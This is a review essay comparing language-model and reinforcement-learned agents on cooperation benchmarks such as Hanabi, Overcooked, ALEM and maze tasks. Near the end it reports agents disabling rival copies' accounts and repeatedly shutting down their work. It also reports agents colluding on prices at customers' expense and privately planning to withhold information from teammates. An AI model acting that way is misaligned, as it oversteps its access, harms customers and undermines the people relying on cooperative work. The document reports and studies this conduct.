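An agent that understands a task may still not know how to do it with a partner. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with randomly generated mazes. Two agents each received a copy of the same maze with about half the squares hidden. They could talk freely but had to agree on every move. As a control, a single agent received both incomplete copies and solved the maze alone. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, so the difficulty of solving mazes or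 combining two maps doesn't fully explain the drop.

In one game, an agent gave positions as row and column while its partner read them as column and row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so neither agent noticed the mismatch at first. The cooks in the mushroom kitchen could have the same trouble with "the left end of the counter" if they are facing each other.

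Some language models can prevent such misunderstandings. OpenAI's o3 opened one maze conversation by specifying a coordinate system, asking for the missing squares and proposing the next step, whereas the smaller GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols meant. Davidson and colleagues also found that a weaker model did much better when a stronger one handled the first few messages. This suggests that part of the weaker model's difficulty was setting up a shared way of talking about the maze. A designer could provide this in advance for a known task, but not for every new one.

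## Experiments that put both kinds of agent in the same game

If the argument for language-model agents is right, they should outscore reinforcement-learned agents when a task changes. A direct test would put both kinds of agent in a condition that neither has practised. Most published comparisons instead use a game that the reinforcement-learned agent has practised and the language model has never played. They show how well the language model plays without practice, but not how well the trained agent copes with change. To interpret each comparison, we therefore need to know what was new to the trained agent.

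### GPT-4 in Overcooked and Hanabi

LLM-Coordination, which Agashe and colleagues released in 2023 and revised in 2025, tested both kinds of agent with familiar and unfamiliar partners. That comparison is still useful, but the scores are a poor guide to current models because the best language model in the study was GPT-4-turbo.

In the first test, two copies of each agent cooked together in the five original Overcooked kitchens. The trained agents were the baselines of Carroll and colleagues. One had learned by self-play with PPO, and the other by population-based training, in which a group of agents learns together. The average scores in four of the kitchens were:

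| Kitchen | Self-play | Population-based training | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 199 | 217 | 173 | 160 |
| Coordination Ring | 191 | 174 | 140 | 67 |
| Forced Coordination | 152 | 170 | 180 | 120 |
| Counter Circuit | 122 | 140 | 160 | 160 |

In the fifth kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, GPT-4-turbo scored 260 and again beat both trained agents, so it led in three of the five kitchens without any practice. But the trained agents were fairly weak baselines. In every kitchen, the ordinary self-play agents that Gessler and colleagues later trained scored higher when paired with copies of themselves than GPT-4-turbo did, though only by 163 to 160 in Counter Circuit. The two groups may have used different versions of the game, so small differences between their scores mean little.

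The trained agents in this test were already familiar with both the kitchen and the partner. GPT-4-turbo came impressively close to them, but we can't infer from this result what would happen in an unfamiliar kitchen. Some agents trained in a single kitchen have delivered no soup at all in unfamiliar ones.

Agashe and colleagues then paired the agents with a program that imitates human players. They compared GPT-4-turbo with an agent that Carroll and colleagues had trained alongside a similar imitation of human play. GPT-4-turbo scored higher in nine of the ten combinations of kitchen and starting side. In Forced Coordination, for example, it scored 120 to the trained agent's 59 from one side and 80 to 77 from the other. Another trained agent, built with a method for coping with people's biases, scored higher than GPT-4-turbo from both sides in Asymmetric Advantages (300 and 217, against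 180 and 200). GPT-4-turbo played only one game from each side. All the trained agents had practised in these kitchens, so only the partner could have been new to them.

In Hanabi, the trained agents scored much higher than the language models. Three of them scored between 23.92 and 24.10 out of 25 when paired with copies of themselves, while GPT-4-turbo scored 13.33 and GPT-4o 8.33. GPT-4-turbo's score depended on two extra steps in the scaffold, which had it interpret its partner's actions before choosing its own and check its move for fatal errors. Without the first step it scored 10.33. Without either step it scored 4.33 and lost all three lives in every game.

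Agashe and colleagues suggest that Overcooked is easier for language models because everything is visible, so the next useful step usually follows from the state of the kitchen. A Hanabi player must consider what its partner knows and how its partner will interpret a hint. Results from 198 multiple-choice questions about situations in four cooperative games support this explanation. GPT-4-turbo correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the state of the game, but fewer than 40% of those about the best next move for the team.

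### Swapping partners in Hanabi

Agashe and colleagues also gave each agent a new Hanabi partner. The trained agent in this test was the Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, which learns by self-play. The new partners were agents from the first and fourth rounds of off-belief learning. The average scores were:

| Agent | With its own copy | With a first-round agent | With a fourth-round agent |
|---|---|---|---|
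| SAD | 23.66 | 11.33 | 8.00 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 13.66 | 15.00 | 12.00 |

SAD lost more than half of its score with each new partner, while GPT-4-turbo's score hardly changed. GPT-4-turbo also scored about 4 points higher than SAD with each of these partners, but each average comes from only three games. With the first-round partner, the reported margins of error are 2.94 points for GPT-4-turbo and 4.00 for SAD, so that lead could easily be luck. The lead with the fourth-round partner is clearer.

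The choice of SAD matters more than the number of games. Its training did nothing to prepare it for unfamiliar partners, although methods that do so already existed. Agents trained by one such method, off-belief learning, have scored higher with other unfamiliar partners than SAD did here. Because the partners differ, we can't rank these agents against GPT-4-turbo, but their scores suggest that a better-prepared trained agent would have matched or beaten it. The experiment supports only the claim that a language-model agent can cope with new partners better than a trained agent that relies on private conventions.

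The first-round partner was also unusually easy for a language model to understand, because it uses almost no conventions. GPT-4-turbo scored 3 points lower with the fourth-round agent, which uses more of them.

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) is a later benchmark with a much better design for this question. The researchers trained human-like partners on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi site, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for drifting away from human habits. Each agent under test plays 1,000 games with these partners. The tested agents included some trained with off-belief learning and fictitious co-play, and a language-model agent built on DeepSeek-R1. The researchers concluded that both kinds of agent still had significant difficulty playing with human-like partners.

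The gap between 13 and 24 points is also out of date. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that newer language models, which reason at length before answering, play Hanabi significantly better than earlier ones. It notes that the trained agents scored about 24 in two-player games and do substantially worse in larger teams.

### Unfamiliar players in Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a collection of multi-agent games that tests an agent with players it has not met. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) used four of these games to test a language-model agent that forms explicit theories about the other players. One is a cooperative cooking game with a partner whose skill varies. Two are versions of a competitive game similar to rock-paper-scissors, one for two players and one for eight. The last is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is tempted to exploit the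 other.

The agent asks a language model to write hypotheses about another player's strategy, such as "always defects". It then predicts that player's behaviour from each hypothesis and keeps a running value $V$ for how well the predictions turn out:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

Here $r$ is 1 after a correct prediction and −1 after a wrong one. The agent accepts a hypothesis once $V$ passes 0.7. If $V$ starts at zero, four correct predictions in a row raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so the agent accepts the hypothesis after the fourth. One wrong prediction then lowers $V$ to 0.23, and the agent goes back to comparing hypotheses. The agent can therefore quickly drop a hypothesis when a partner changes strategy, but a single unlucky prediction can also make it drop a good one.

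Cross and colleagues compared this agent with two trained ones. They trained the first with PPO, in a population of agents that shared one network. The second used OPRE, a method that learns high-level responses to other players, and they took its scores from an earlier publication. In 30 scenarios, every agent faced programmed players with various strategies, and the language-model agent's prompts contained no information about those strategies. They report that their agent did better than the trained agents in three of the four games, although those agents had trained for up to a billion steps or more. Elsewhere in the paper, they claim a significant lead in all four games.

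The trained agents had therefore played these games before, but not with these players. This makes the experiment a fairer test of transfer to new partners than self-play in Overcooked. However, most of its games reward something other than cooperation. Predicting that an opponent will play "rock" and exploiting that choice is a different skill from working out which part of a shared job to take. As with ProAgent, a path-finding program makes the individual moves.

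### ALEM

The most detailed comparison uses ALEM, a survival game that Tessera and colleagues introduced in June 2026. It extends Craftax-Coop, which Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues designed for reinforcement-learned agents (*Multi-Agent Craftax*, 2025). In Craftax-Coop, a miner, a forager and a warrior explore nine floors, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Only the miner can make pickaxes and only the forager can collect water, so the players have to trade.

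Even this game is hard for trained agents. Al Omari and colleagues trained agents with three methods for a billion steps each. With one method, the warrior never learned to make a stone sword, which requires stone from the miner. The game is hard partly because many actions have delayed consequences. If a player doesn't share water, its teammate's health may not fall until many steps later, and the player can't tell from reward alone which earlier action caused the drop.

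ALEM adds tasks that explicitly require teamwork. A program generates new ones for every game by selecting some of the trees, ores, monsters and building sites and giving each a requirement. In a synchronous task, two or three players have to act on the same target in the same step. Some of these tasks fail if a player acts alone, while others give a bonus for acting together. In a handover, one player starts the job and another has to finish it within a time limit.

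A single number, $\alpha$, controls the difficulty without changing the map. It is 0.3 on Easy, 0.6 on Medium and 0.9 on Hard. A player who attempts another role's job succeeds with probability $1-\alpha$, so a warrior making a pickaxe succeeds 70% of the time on Easy and 10% on Hard. Players have 9 to 17 steps for a handover on Easy and 3 to 6 on Hard.

The team scores once for each achievement, whichever player unlocks it. Ordinary achievements are worth up to 217 points and coordination achievements up to 159. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, earned 13.8% of the ordinary points and 17.5% of the coordination points on Hard, so its total was

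$$\frac{0.138\times 217+0.175\times 159}{376}\approx 15.4\%$$

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models, each in a team of three copies. Each team played 20 games at each difficulty, or 10 for the costly proprietary models. They also trained MARL agents with four algorithms for 100 million or a billion steps, and they report the best algorithm for each training length. The table gives scores as percentages of the available points.

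| Team | Coordination, Easy | Coordination, Medium | Coordination, Hard | Ordinary tasks, Hard | Total, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.0 | 23.4 | 17.5 | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.6 | 10.6 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Average of 13 language models | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| MARL, 100 million steps | 20.0 | 17.0 | 5.6 | 12.2 | 9.4 |
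| MARL, a billion steps | 22.0 | 19.8 | 17.6 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Three people | 28.3 | – | 18.9 | 24.4 | 22.1 |

On Hard, Gemini matched the coordination and total score of agents trained for a billion steps. It coordinated somewhat better than they did on Medium and somewhat worse on Easy. The language models' average total score was far lower, at about 6% on every difficulty. That average includes some small and old models, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama that scored 0.9%, so it is a poor guide to how well the best available models play. The strongest models tested date from early 2026, and Tessera and colleagues tested none of Anthropic's Claude models.

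GPT-5.4's results show that a model can be good at the game without being equally good at teamwork. It ranked second to Gemini on ordinary tasks and traded more than any other model, but several much smaller models coordinated better. On Hard, the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 earned 9.5% of the coordination points, more than twice GPT-5.4's share, even though the scaffold could extract a valid action from only about 62% of Gemma's replies.

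The human score comes from three of the researchers, who played one session on Easy and one on Hard. They stopped the Hard game after 455 of the 10,000 permitted steps, when their total was already higher than any agent's. One session can't give a reliable average, but it shows that the agents scored well below what is possible.

### What ALEM's trained agents had practised

The researchers tested the trained agents only within their training distribution. Each test game had a new map and new coordination tasks, but it came from the same program as the training games. The rules were also the same, and the agents played with teammates they had trained with. Judging by the policies in alem-world's *Alem RL Baselines*, the researchers also trained a separate set of agents for each difficulty.

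Gemini's tie with these agents therefore shows strong zero-shot ability, but it doesn't show that Gemini transfers better. Nobody measured how much the trained agents' performance drops when conditions change. The published policies would allow a partial test. They load only if settings such as team size and the number of message channels match those used in training, but a policy trained on Easy could presumably play on Hard without being rebuilt.

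The tie makes it likely that Gemini would beat a trained agent in a comparable game that was new to both. The trained agent would have little relevant training, whereas Gemini reached this level from instructions alone. This assumes that Gemini would do equally well in other games, which an experiment in one environment can't establish.

The result also depends on how long the MARL agents train. On Hard coordination, Gemini scored 17.5%, compared with 5.6% for agents trained for 100 million steps, and was level with agents trained for a billion. When Tessera and colleagues trained their strongest method for 3 billion steps, its total score on Hard rose to 18%, above Gemini's 15.4%, and was still improving.

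### Construction tasks

The language models' clearest advantage was in construction. Averaged over the three difficulties, Gemini earned 7% of the points for construction, no other language model earned more than 2%, and the agents trained by reinforcement learning for a billion steps earned none. A shelter takes 10 wood and 5 stone. A forge takes 10 stone, 3 iron and 2 coal, and players need a stone pickaxe to mine the iron. Once they have the materials, the players have to meet at the site and either build in the same step or complete a handover.

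A learner that starts with random actions has to complete this whole sequence by chance before it receives any reward for the building. Tessera and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives stronger language models a limited advantage in such tasks. That may be right, but the prompt also listed the materials for each building and explained how to build it, all of which the trained agents had to discover. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of Gemini's pretraining from the effect of the prompt. The instructions alone were clearly not enough, since most language models scored close to zero.

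### Removing messages, notes and reasoning

To find out what the language models relied on, Tessera and colleagues removed parts of the scaffold on Hard. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off entirely, so they set it to the lowest level. The table gives percentages of the available points.

| Set-up | Gemini, coordination | Gemini, ordinary | Gemma 4 31B, coordination | Gemma 4 31B, ordinary |
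|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Little or no reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Removing messages hurt coordination most and changed ordinary play much less. A typical early message from Gemini was a plan for all three players to stand on different sides of a tree and chop it together when everyone was ready. The researchers used another language model to classify samples of the messages from all three difficulties. Of these, 36% of Gemini's messages and 22% of Gemma's were about timing. This may explain why Gemini coordinated better, since many of the tasks depend on players acting in the same step. Both models' messages were mostly plans and instructions, and fewer than 2% of their messages on Hard contained a question.

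Gemini also seemed to gain from its private notes, though the evidence is weaker. It often used them to list its next few moves, whereas Gemma mostly recorded positions and other facts that the next observation would contain anyway. Neither model often noted past failures, such as a blocked route, though doing so seems useful because the agent's only other record of the game covers the last eight turns.

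Messages matter to the results, which makes the language models harder to compare with the trained agents. Each language model could send up to 400 characters of free text per turn. The MARL agents could only choose among a few fixed signals, and they had to learn what the signals meant during training. With these signals, the MARL agents reached 17.6% on Hard, while Gemini without messages fell to 5.3%. Gemini's result with messages depends on its teammates understanding English, which they did because they were copies of Gemini.

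### Telling a model less about the rules

Tessera and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B three versions of the instructions on Hard to test how much prior knowledge of Craftax could help a model. Messages were available in all three.

| What the instructions covered | Ordinary tasks | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| The actions and the names of the achievements | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Also survival, roles, crafting and trading | 10.1% | 0.7% |
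| Also joint actions, with reminders during play | 7.3% | 8.8% |

With only the action list, Gemma did about as well on ordinary tasks as it did with the full instructions, so it may have learned from pretraining how this kind of game usually goes. But it hardly coordinated until the prompt explained how joint actions work and which nearby targets needed more than one player. Gemma's coordination score therefore probably doesn't come from having memorised the game. The result also shows that background knowledge about games and teamwork didn't lead the model to discover the joint tasks during play.

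The last version added the rules for joint actions and the reminders at the same time, so we can't tell which helped. The trained agents' observations contain similar reminders, such as a countdown for each handover, but these are numbers or symbols whose meaning an agent has to learn from reward.

Another test with Gemma 4 31B checked whether ALEM is hard because of teamwork or just because of the underlying game. Playing alone, Gemma earned 12.8% of the ordinary points. Its score fell to 11.4% with two teammates, 10.1% when the players also had roles, and 7.3% in the full game on Hard. Most of the adjacent scores are too close to tell apart, but the drop from the first to the last is substantial. Having to cooperate seems to have made Gemma worse at tasks it could do alone.

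### Mixed teams of language models

Agashe and colleagues concluded that language-model agents are robust to unfamiliar partners. ALEM gives reason to doubt that this holds generally. Tessera and colleagues formed six teams on Hard, each of three different models, and compared each team's score with the average its members achieved when playing with copies of themselves. All six mixed teams coordinated worse, by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

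The largest loss was in a team with Gemini as the warrior and two Gemma models in the other roles. It earned 5.0% of the coordination points, while its members averaged 11.9% when teamed with copies of themselves. Rotating the roles so that Gemini became the miner raised the score to 8.6%. The models could talk to one another freely, so a shared language was not enough to prevent the loss. They may have differed in how far ahead they planned or how they expected teammates to respond.

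Five of the six teams did better than their members' average on ordinary tasks, and the mean gain across all six was 1.1 points. Some of this gain may come from the scoring, because an achievement counts if any player unlocks it, so one strong player can collect many for the whole team.

This evidence is preliminary because it comes from only six teams, most of which played ten games. The trained agents have no comparable result because they always played with the teammates they had trained with. If policies from separate training runs use their signals differently, their performance together might drop far more than the language models' did.

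### Changing the task on purpose

In all these comparisons, the trained agents faced at most new partners or new maps from the generator used in training. *Zero-Shot Utility and Efficient Adaptation in Vision-Language Multi-Agent Control* (2026) changed the task itself. Its agents cooperate in a pursuit game where each sees only part of its surroundings. The researchers varied the game's appearance, the meaning of its elements, the layout of the observations, the number of agents and the size of the environment.

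The experiments compared MARL agents with vision-language models, language models that also take images as input. Some of the vision-language models had no training for the game. Others were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 25,000 demonstrations of expert play, using a low-compute method that adjusts only a small number of added weights. Both kinds of agent acted on the same limited local view.

The vision-language models were useful even without fine-tuning, while MARL agents could barely function at the beginning of training. Outperforming a network with random weights is easy, so the comparison with fully trained agents is more informative. The fine-tuned vision-language models were especially robust when the game's appearance or the meaning of its elements changed. The trained MARL agents were strongest in the game they had trained on, and they also stayed ahead in some of the variants that demanded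 the most coordination.

This is the most direct evidence for the claim that language models transfer better, and it supports only part of that claim. Broad pretraining should help an agent recognise a familiar object under a new appearance. But the trained agents' lead in some coordination-heavy variants counts against premise 4, that the benefit extends to cooperation. Those variants may have resembled the original game closely enough for the trained agents' practised teamwork to carry over.

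The robust models had also been trained on expert play, so their results reflect both pretraining and this further training. In Hanabi, training on expert play can help a language model a great deal, but the gain depends heavily on the set-up. Sudhakar and colleagues fine-tuned two small text classifiers on games played by an off-belief learning agent, and the classifiers scored up to 23 points out of 25. A generative language model with similar training scored only about 4.5. The expert in that experiment was itself trained by reinforcement learning, which had to happen before the language models could imitate it.

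### What each side had to work with

Language models get the rules in writing, while trained agents have to infer them from reward. In a game the trained agents have practised, that practice roughly makes up for the lack of written rules. A billion steps of ALEM amount to at least 100,000 games, which is enough to learn the common rules, though evidently not the construction tasks. In a new game, only the language model has instructions, so a fairer comparison would use an agent trained on many written goals, as DeepMind's XLand agents were.

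The size of each decision also affects the comparison. In Overcooked, a language model chooses multi-step actions, while a trained agent chooses each step. This spares the language model a lot of spatial reasoning but may make it slower to react when a partner blocks the way. Comparisons in Hanabi and ALEM avoid this difference. In Hanabi, both kinds of agent choose from the same hints, plays and discards. In ALEM, each reply from a language model must name one basic action from the same game, and both kinds of agent are also told which actions are currently possible.

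Both sides benefited from tuning. Tessera and colleagues searched over learning rates and other settings for the MARL algorithms, using a smaller version of the game, and reported the best algorithm for each difficulty level. Agashe and colleagues say their language models' prompts needed careful manual work. Gemini was the best of 13 language models, so its tie with the MARL agents is between the best of each group. A language model picked at random from the 13 would do much worse.

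Computing costs are harder to compare, because a trained agent needs a lot of computation before its first real game and very little afterwards. A billion-step training run in ALEM takes less than two days on one graphics processor. The openly available language models needed 10 to 30 hours for 20 games at one difficulty, on three processors. If each model used all three, that is between 1.5 and 4.5 processor-hours per game. A full training run would then cost about as much as 11 to 32 games with a language model:

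$$\frac{48}{4.5}\approx 11, \qquad \frac{48}{1.5}=32$$

This estimate is rough because the processors were of different types. It also leaves out the computation used to find good training settings for the trained agent and the enormous amount used to pretrain the language model. Still, it suggests that a language model needs less computation to try out a new game, while a trained agent needs less to play the same game thousands of times.

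None of these scores reflects how long the agents took to respond. ALEM waits for every player to choose, and each language model may write up to 8,192 tokens, or several thousand words, before each move. The Melting Pot agent calls its language model eight times whenever it reconsiders another player, and twice once it has accepted a hypothesis. Agashe and colleagues judged GPT-4-turbo too slow for real-time play even in Overcooked. If the game didn't pause, a soup might be ready before such an agent had decided who should fetch the plate, while a small trained network could choose a move at every step.

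## Where language-model agents fail to coordinate

Premise 4 is that a language model's general competence carries over to cooperation. In ALEM, Tessera and colleagues found that a model could do well on ordinary tasks and badly on coordination, but a team in a survival game can lose points for reasons other than poor coordination. Other experiments isolate teamwork better, either by simplifying the game until little else can go wrong or by comparing a team with a single agent doing the same job.

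### A light bulb without a code

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models in nine small games. One is the cat-and-dog game in which agents trained by off-belief learning give up 5 points to remove the wall between Alice and Bob instead of using the free light as a code. A correct guess by Bob again earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 10. In this version, either player can also bail out, which earns the pair 1 point if Alice does it and half a point if Bob does.

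Suppose Alice uses the light as a code and Bob reads it as she intended with probability $q$. The pair's expected score is

$$10q-10(1-q)=20q-10$$

Removing the wall gives a guaranteed 5 points, so using the code is better only if $q$ is above 0.75. Nothing in the game favours "on means cat" over "on means dog", so with a stranger $q$ is about 0.5 and using the code earns about 0 points on average. If Bob sees only the light, he should guess when $q$ is above 0.525 and bail out otherwise.

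The prompts explained cross-play and told the models to aim for a high cross-play score, but many of them used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that neither code was inherently better and that the wall guaranteed 5 points, but still chose the light, using "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" most naturally meant dog. Some models used no code at all. Grok 4.1 Fast switched the light on whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not learn the animal from the light, and two copies of the model playing together averaged −0.75 points.

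Bigger models were not reliably better. Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall as Alice and bailed out as Bob when they saw only the light. The much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did neither. The behavior of the newest models in the study varied a lot with how much reasoning they were set to do. The table shows how often each one removed the wall.

| Model | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
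|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

OpenAI's later model did much worse than the older GPT-5.2, which removed the wall about 75% of the time. More reasoning tended to lower the scores of two smaller models. GPT-5 mini's score fell from 3.23 points at the low reasoning setting to 0.86 at the high one, because it more often assumed a shared convention that didn't exist. The study doesn't include any GPT-6 models.

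Hayler and colleagues suggest two causes: the models don't recognise that no convention exists, and they reason poorly about what their partner will believe. The game can't distinguish between these causes, but a further test shows that the models weren't relying on a code of their own. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 chose the safe option of removing the wall only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it switched the light on for both animals, so the light didn't indicate which animal was present.

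### When names help and when they compete

Language models may know customs from text that could settle ties between equally good strategies, and sometimes this works. In one card game, agents trained by traditional zero-shot coordination methods settle for a safe 8 points because two codes are tied at 10. Language models that wrote a program for both players in advance nearly always got the 10, because they independently matched the first letter to the first number. In another game, where one player picks a card to hint at a different card, models choosing one move at a time did about as well as people.

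The same habit caused failures in the cat-and-dog game. Some programs paired "cat", which comes first alphabetically, with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they paired "cat" with "off". An agent reading the game in German might reverse the order, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*. In a game with several levers, one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another had a big red arrow. Either lever would have worked if every agent had chosen it, but Claude Opus 4.5 picked the arrow in all six runs while Gemini 3 Pro picked the higher payment. Pretraining can therefore give agents several plausible conventions but no way to know which one a stranger will use.

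### Coordination-friendly definitions

Hayler and colleagues propose that independent developers put the same short statement of principles, which they call a "coordination-friendly definition", in their agents' prompts. Under their handwritten version, an agent should avoid any action that depends on a code that could be swapped for an equivalent one, or on a division of roles that two identical players could reverse. Developers still have to agree on the statement in advance, but the same one is meant to work for every game.

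With this definition in the prompt, pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast removed the wall every time. Pairings of two different models, drawn from a set of four that included Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 2.9 on average without the definition and exactly 5 with it. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games instead gave an average of about 4.8, though each pairing played only five games.

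The definition lowered scores in a ten-round version of the game, where partners can establish a code as they go. Without it, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both pairs kept giving up points for certainty and scored 50. Hayler and colleagues consider too little coordination preferable to relying on a brittle code, but that depends on the stakes. Without the definition, GPT-5.2 ended up below the safe total in 16% of games, which would be alarming in traffic but a reasonable risk in a kitchen for 33 extra points.

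The researchers also had a language model improve the definition by trial and error. According to the resulting definition, agents should prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. This version improved Grok's results further, but the researchers say neither version suits every coordination problem.

### Solving a problem alone and in a group

A model might score poorly in a team game only because it is bad at the game. To control for this in their maze experiment, Davidson and colleagues also tested each model alone, with either both half-hidden maps or a complete map. The main mazes were six squares by six, and about 30% of the squares were walls. Each model made 100 attempts per condition.

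If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the agents stop $b$ steps from the goal, their score is

$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. With a complete map, about half of the 32 models were nearly perfect. Roughly a third did significantly worse when the information was split between two maps. Nearly all the models showed an additional loss when working with a copy of themselves. The models were from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

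When two different models worked together, their score depended on which spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first, but 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When GPT-4.1 mini started, o3 partly copied its style and planned one step at a time instead of exchanging maps. In a larger sample of pairs, those that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the rest. Planning ahead seemed to help only if the agents had first shared their maps and agreed on the start and the goal.

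The test's design probably explains some of the gap. A lone agent could review its route before submitting it, but a pair's move took effect as soon as both agreed. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore, which the rules didn't clearly forbid, and the grading system couldn't track them. But GPT-5 did almost as well in a pair as alone, even in ten-by-ten mazes, so a large gap was avoidable under this design.

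Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar comparison with newer Claude models. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent also had facts that the others lacked. To choose correctly, the agents had to share their private facts and take one another's seriously. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, so even they sometimes failed to use information that a single agent would have used. Groups of the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

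### When helping costs nothing

Agents can also fail to coordinate because they don't help each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game designed to separate this from a lack of ability. The game has ten agents, 20 rounds and 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces, and a public list shows who holds what. Sending a piece is free and the sender keeps a copy. Helpers gain nothing personally, but all agents are prompted to maximise the whole group's revenue.

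An agent's best policy is to ask for everything it needs, send everything others ask for, and submit finished tasks. A task takes about two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program following this policy finished 204. The researchers then automated requesting and sending separately. A low score with automatic requests means that agents don't send what others need, while a low score with automatic sending means that they don't ask for the right pieces or don't submit their work. The table gives each team's output as a percentage of the program's.

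| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking for it or finishing tasks, while o3 was good at both but reluctant to share. Agents wrote private notes before acting, and the weaker teams' notes included plans to withhold information or bargain with it. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini failed mainly at cooperating.

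That conclusion is more convincing for GPT-5 mini and o3 than for o3-mini. In the normal game, GPT-5 mini answered 45% of requests truthfully and o3 answered 60%, but o3-mini answered 95%, so it was not simply unwilling to share. The automatic system asks every holder for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have struggled with the number of requests. In the normal game, o3 also submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it held all the pieces.

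The remedies also suggest that agents fail in two ways. A 10% bonus for sharing helped models that had withheld information. If such a small bonus makes an agent share, it was probably able to share all along. Step-by-step instructions doubled the output of models that had struggled to carry out the work. The researchers found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its team's output, but eight models from 2025 are too few to rule out a correlation.

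### Partners with different goals

The agents in all these games share a goal. The 2024 Concordia contest instead tested language-model agents with varied partners whose interests only partly agreed. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes scenarios ranging from negotiation to collective action problems, in which everyone gains if enough people contribute but each is tempted to leave it to the others. An agent did well if it found opportunities for mutual gain. The agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Because these agents date from 2024, the results are weak evidence about current models.

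Anthropic set up a sharper conflict between copies of its 2026 models. Three copies of the same model each had to move the same piece of software to a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. Agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had 120 runs each, and most ended by force or were never resolved. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of those runs one agent had first locked the others out.

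This is a big improvement in a situation where no plan could satisfy all three instructions. It doesn't show that Mythos 5 would divide a job well with a partner who wants the same result. In a pricing game, Claude agents that were supposed to compete for profit coordinated easily, at their customers' expense. Even without messages, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

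### Longer jobs and larger teams

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents on 100 tasks in an online role-playing game. In one task, miners dig ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron, and smiths forge weapons. The agents differ in skills and starting position, take turns, and can learn about one another's work only through chat. They walk and fight using single commands, so low-level control should have little effect on the score.

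Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. These are small or older models, so 52% isn't a measure of what the best available models can do. The comparisons within Gemini 3 Flash are more informative:

| Set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 6% |
| Team with a human-written plan but no chat | 18% |
| Team without chat | 23% |
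| One agent with all the roles and items | 29% |
| Normal team | 52% |
| Team with a coordinator who sees every message | 60% |

Unlike in the mazes, a team did much better than a lone agent, but the lone agent probably had far fewer actions available because each agent acts once per round. Even the team with a coordinator failed 40% of the tasks, which suggests that planning and resources were a problem as well as communication. GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many messages per task as Gemini but completed fewer tasks.

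The researchers also report that less than a third of the actions in Gemini's games contributed to success. This figure overstates the waste because it counts every action in a failed task as useless. In successful tasks, about 61% of the actions contributed, and 0.52 × 0.61 gives the reported figure of about 0.32.

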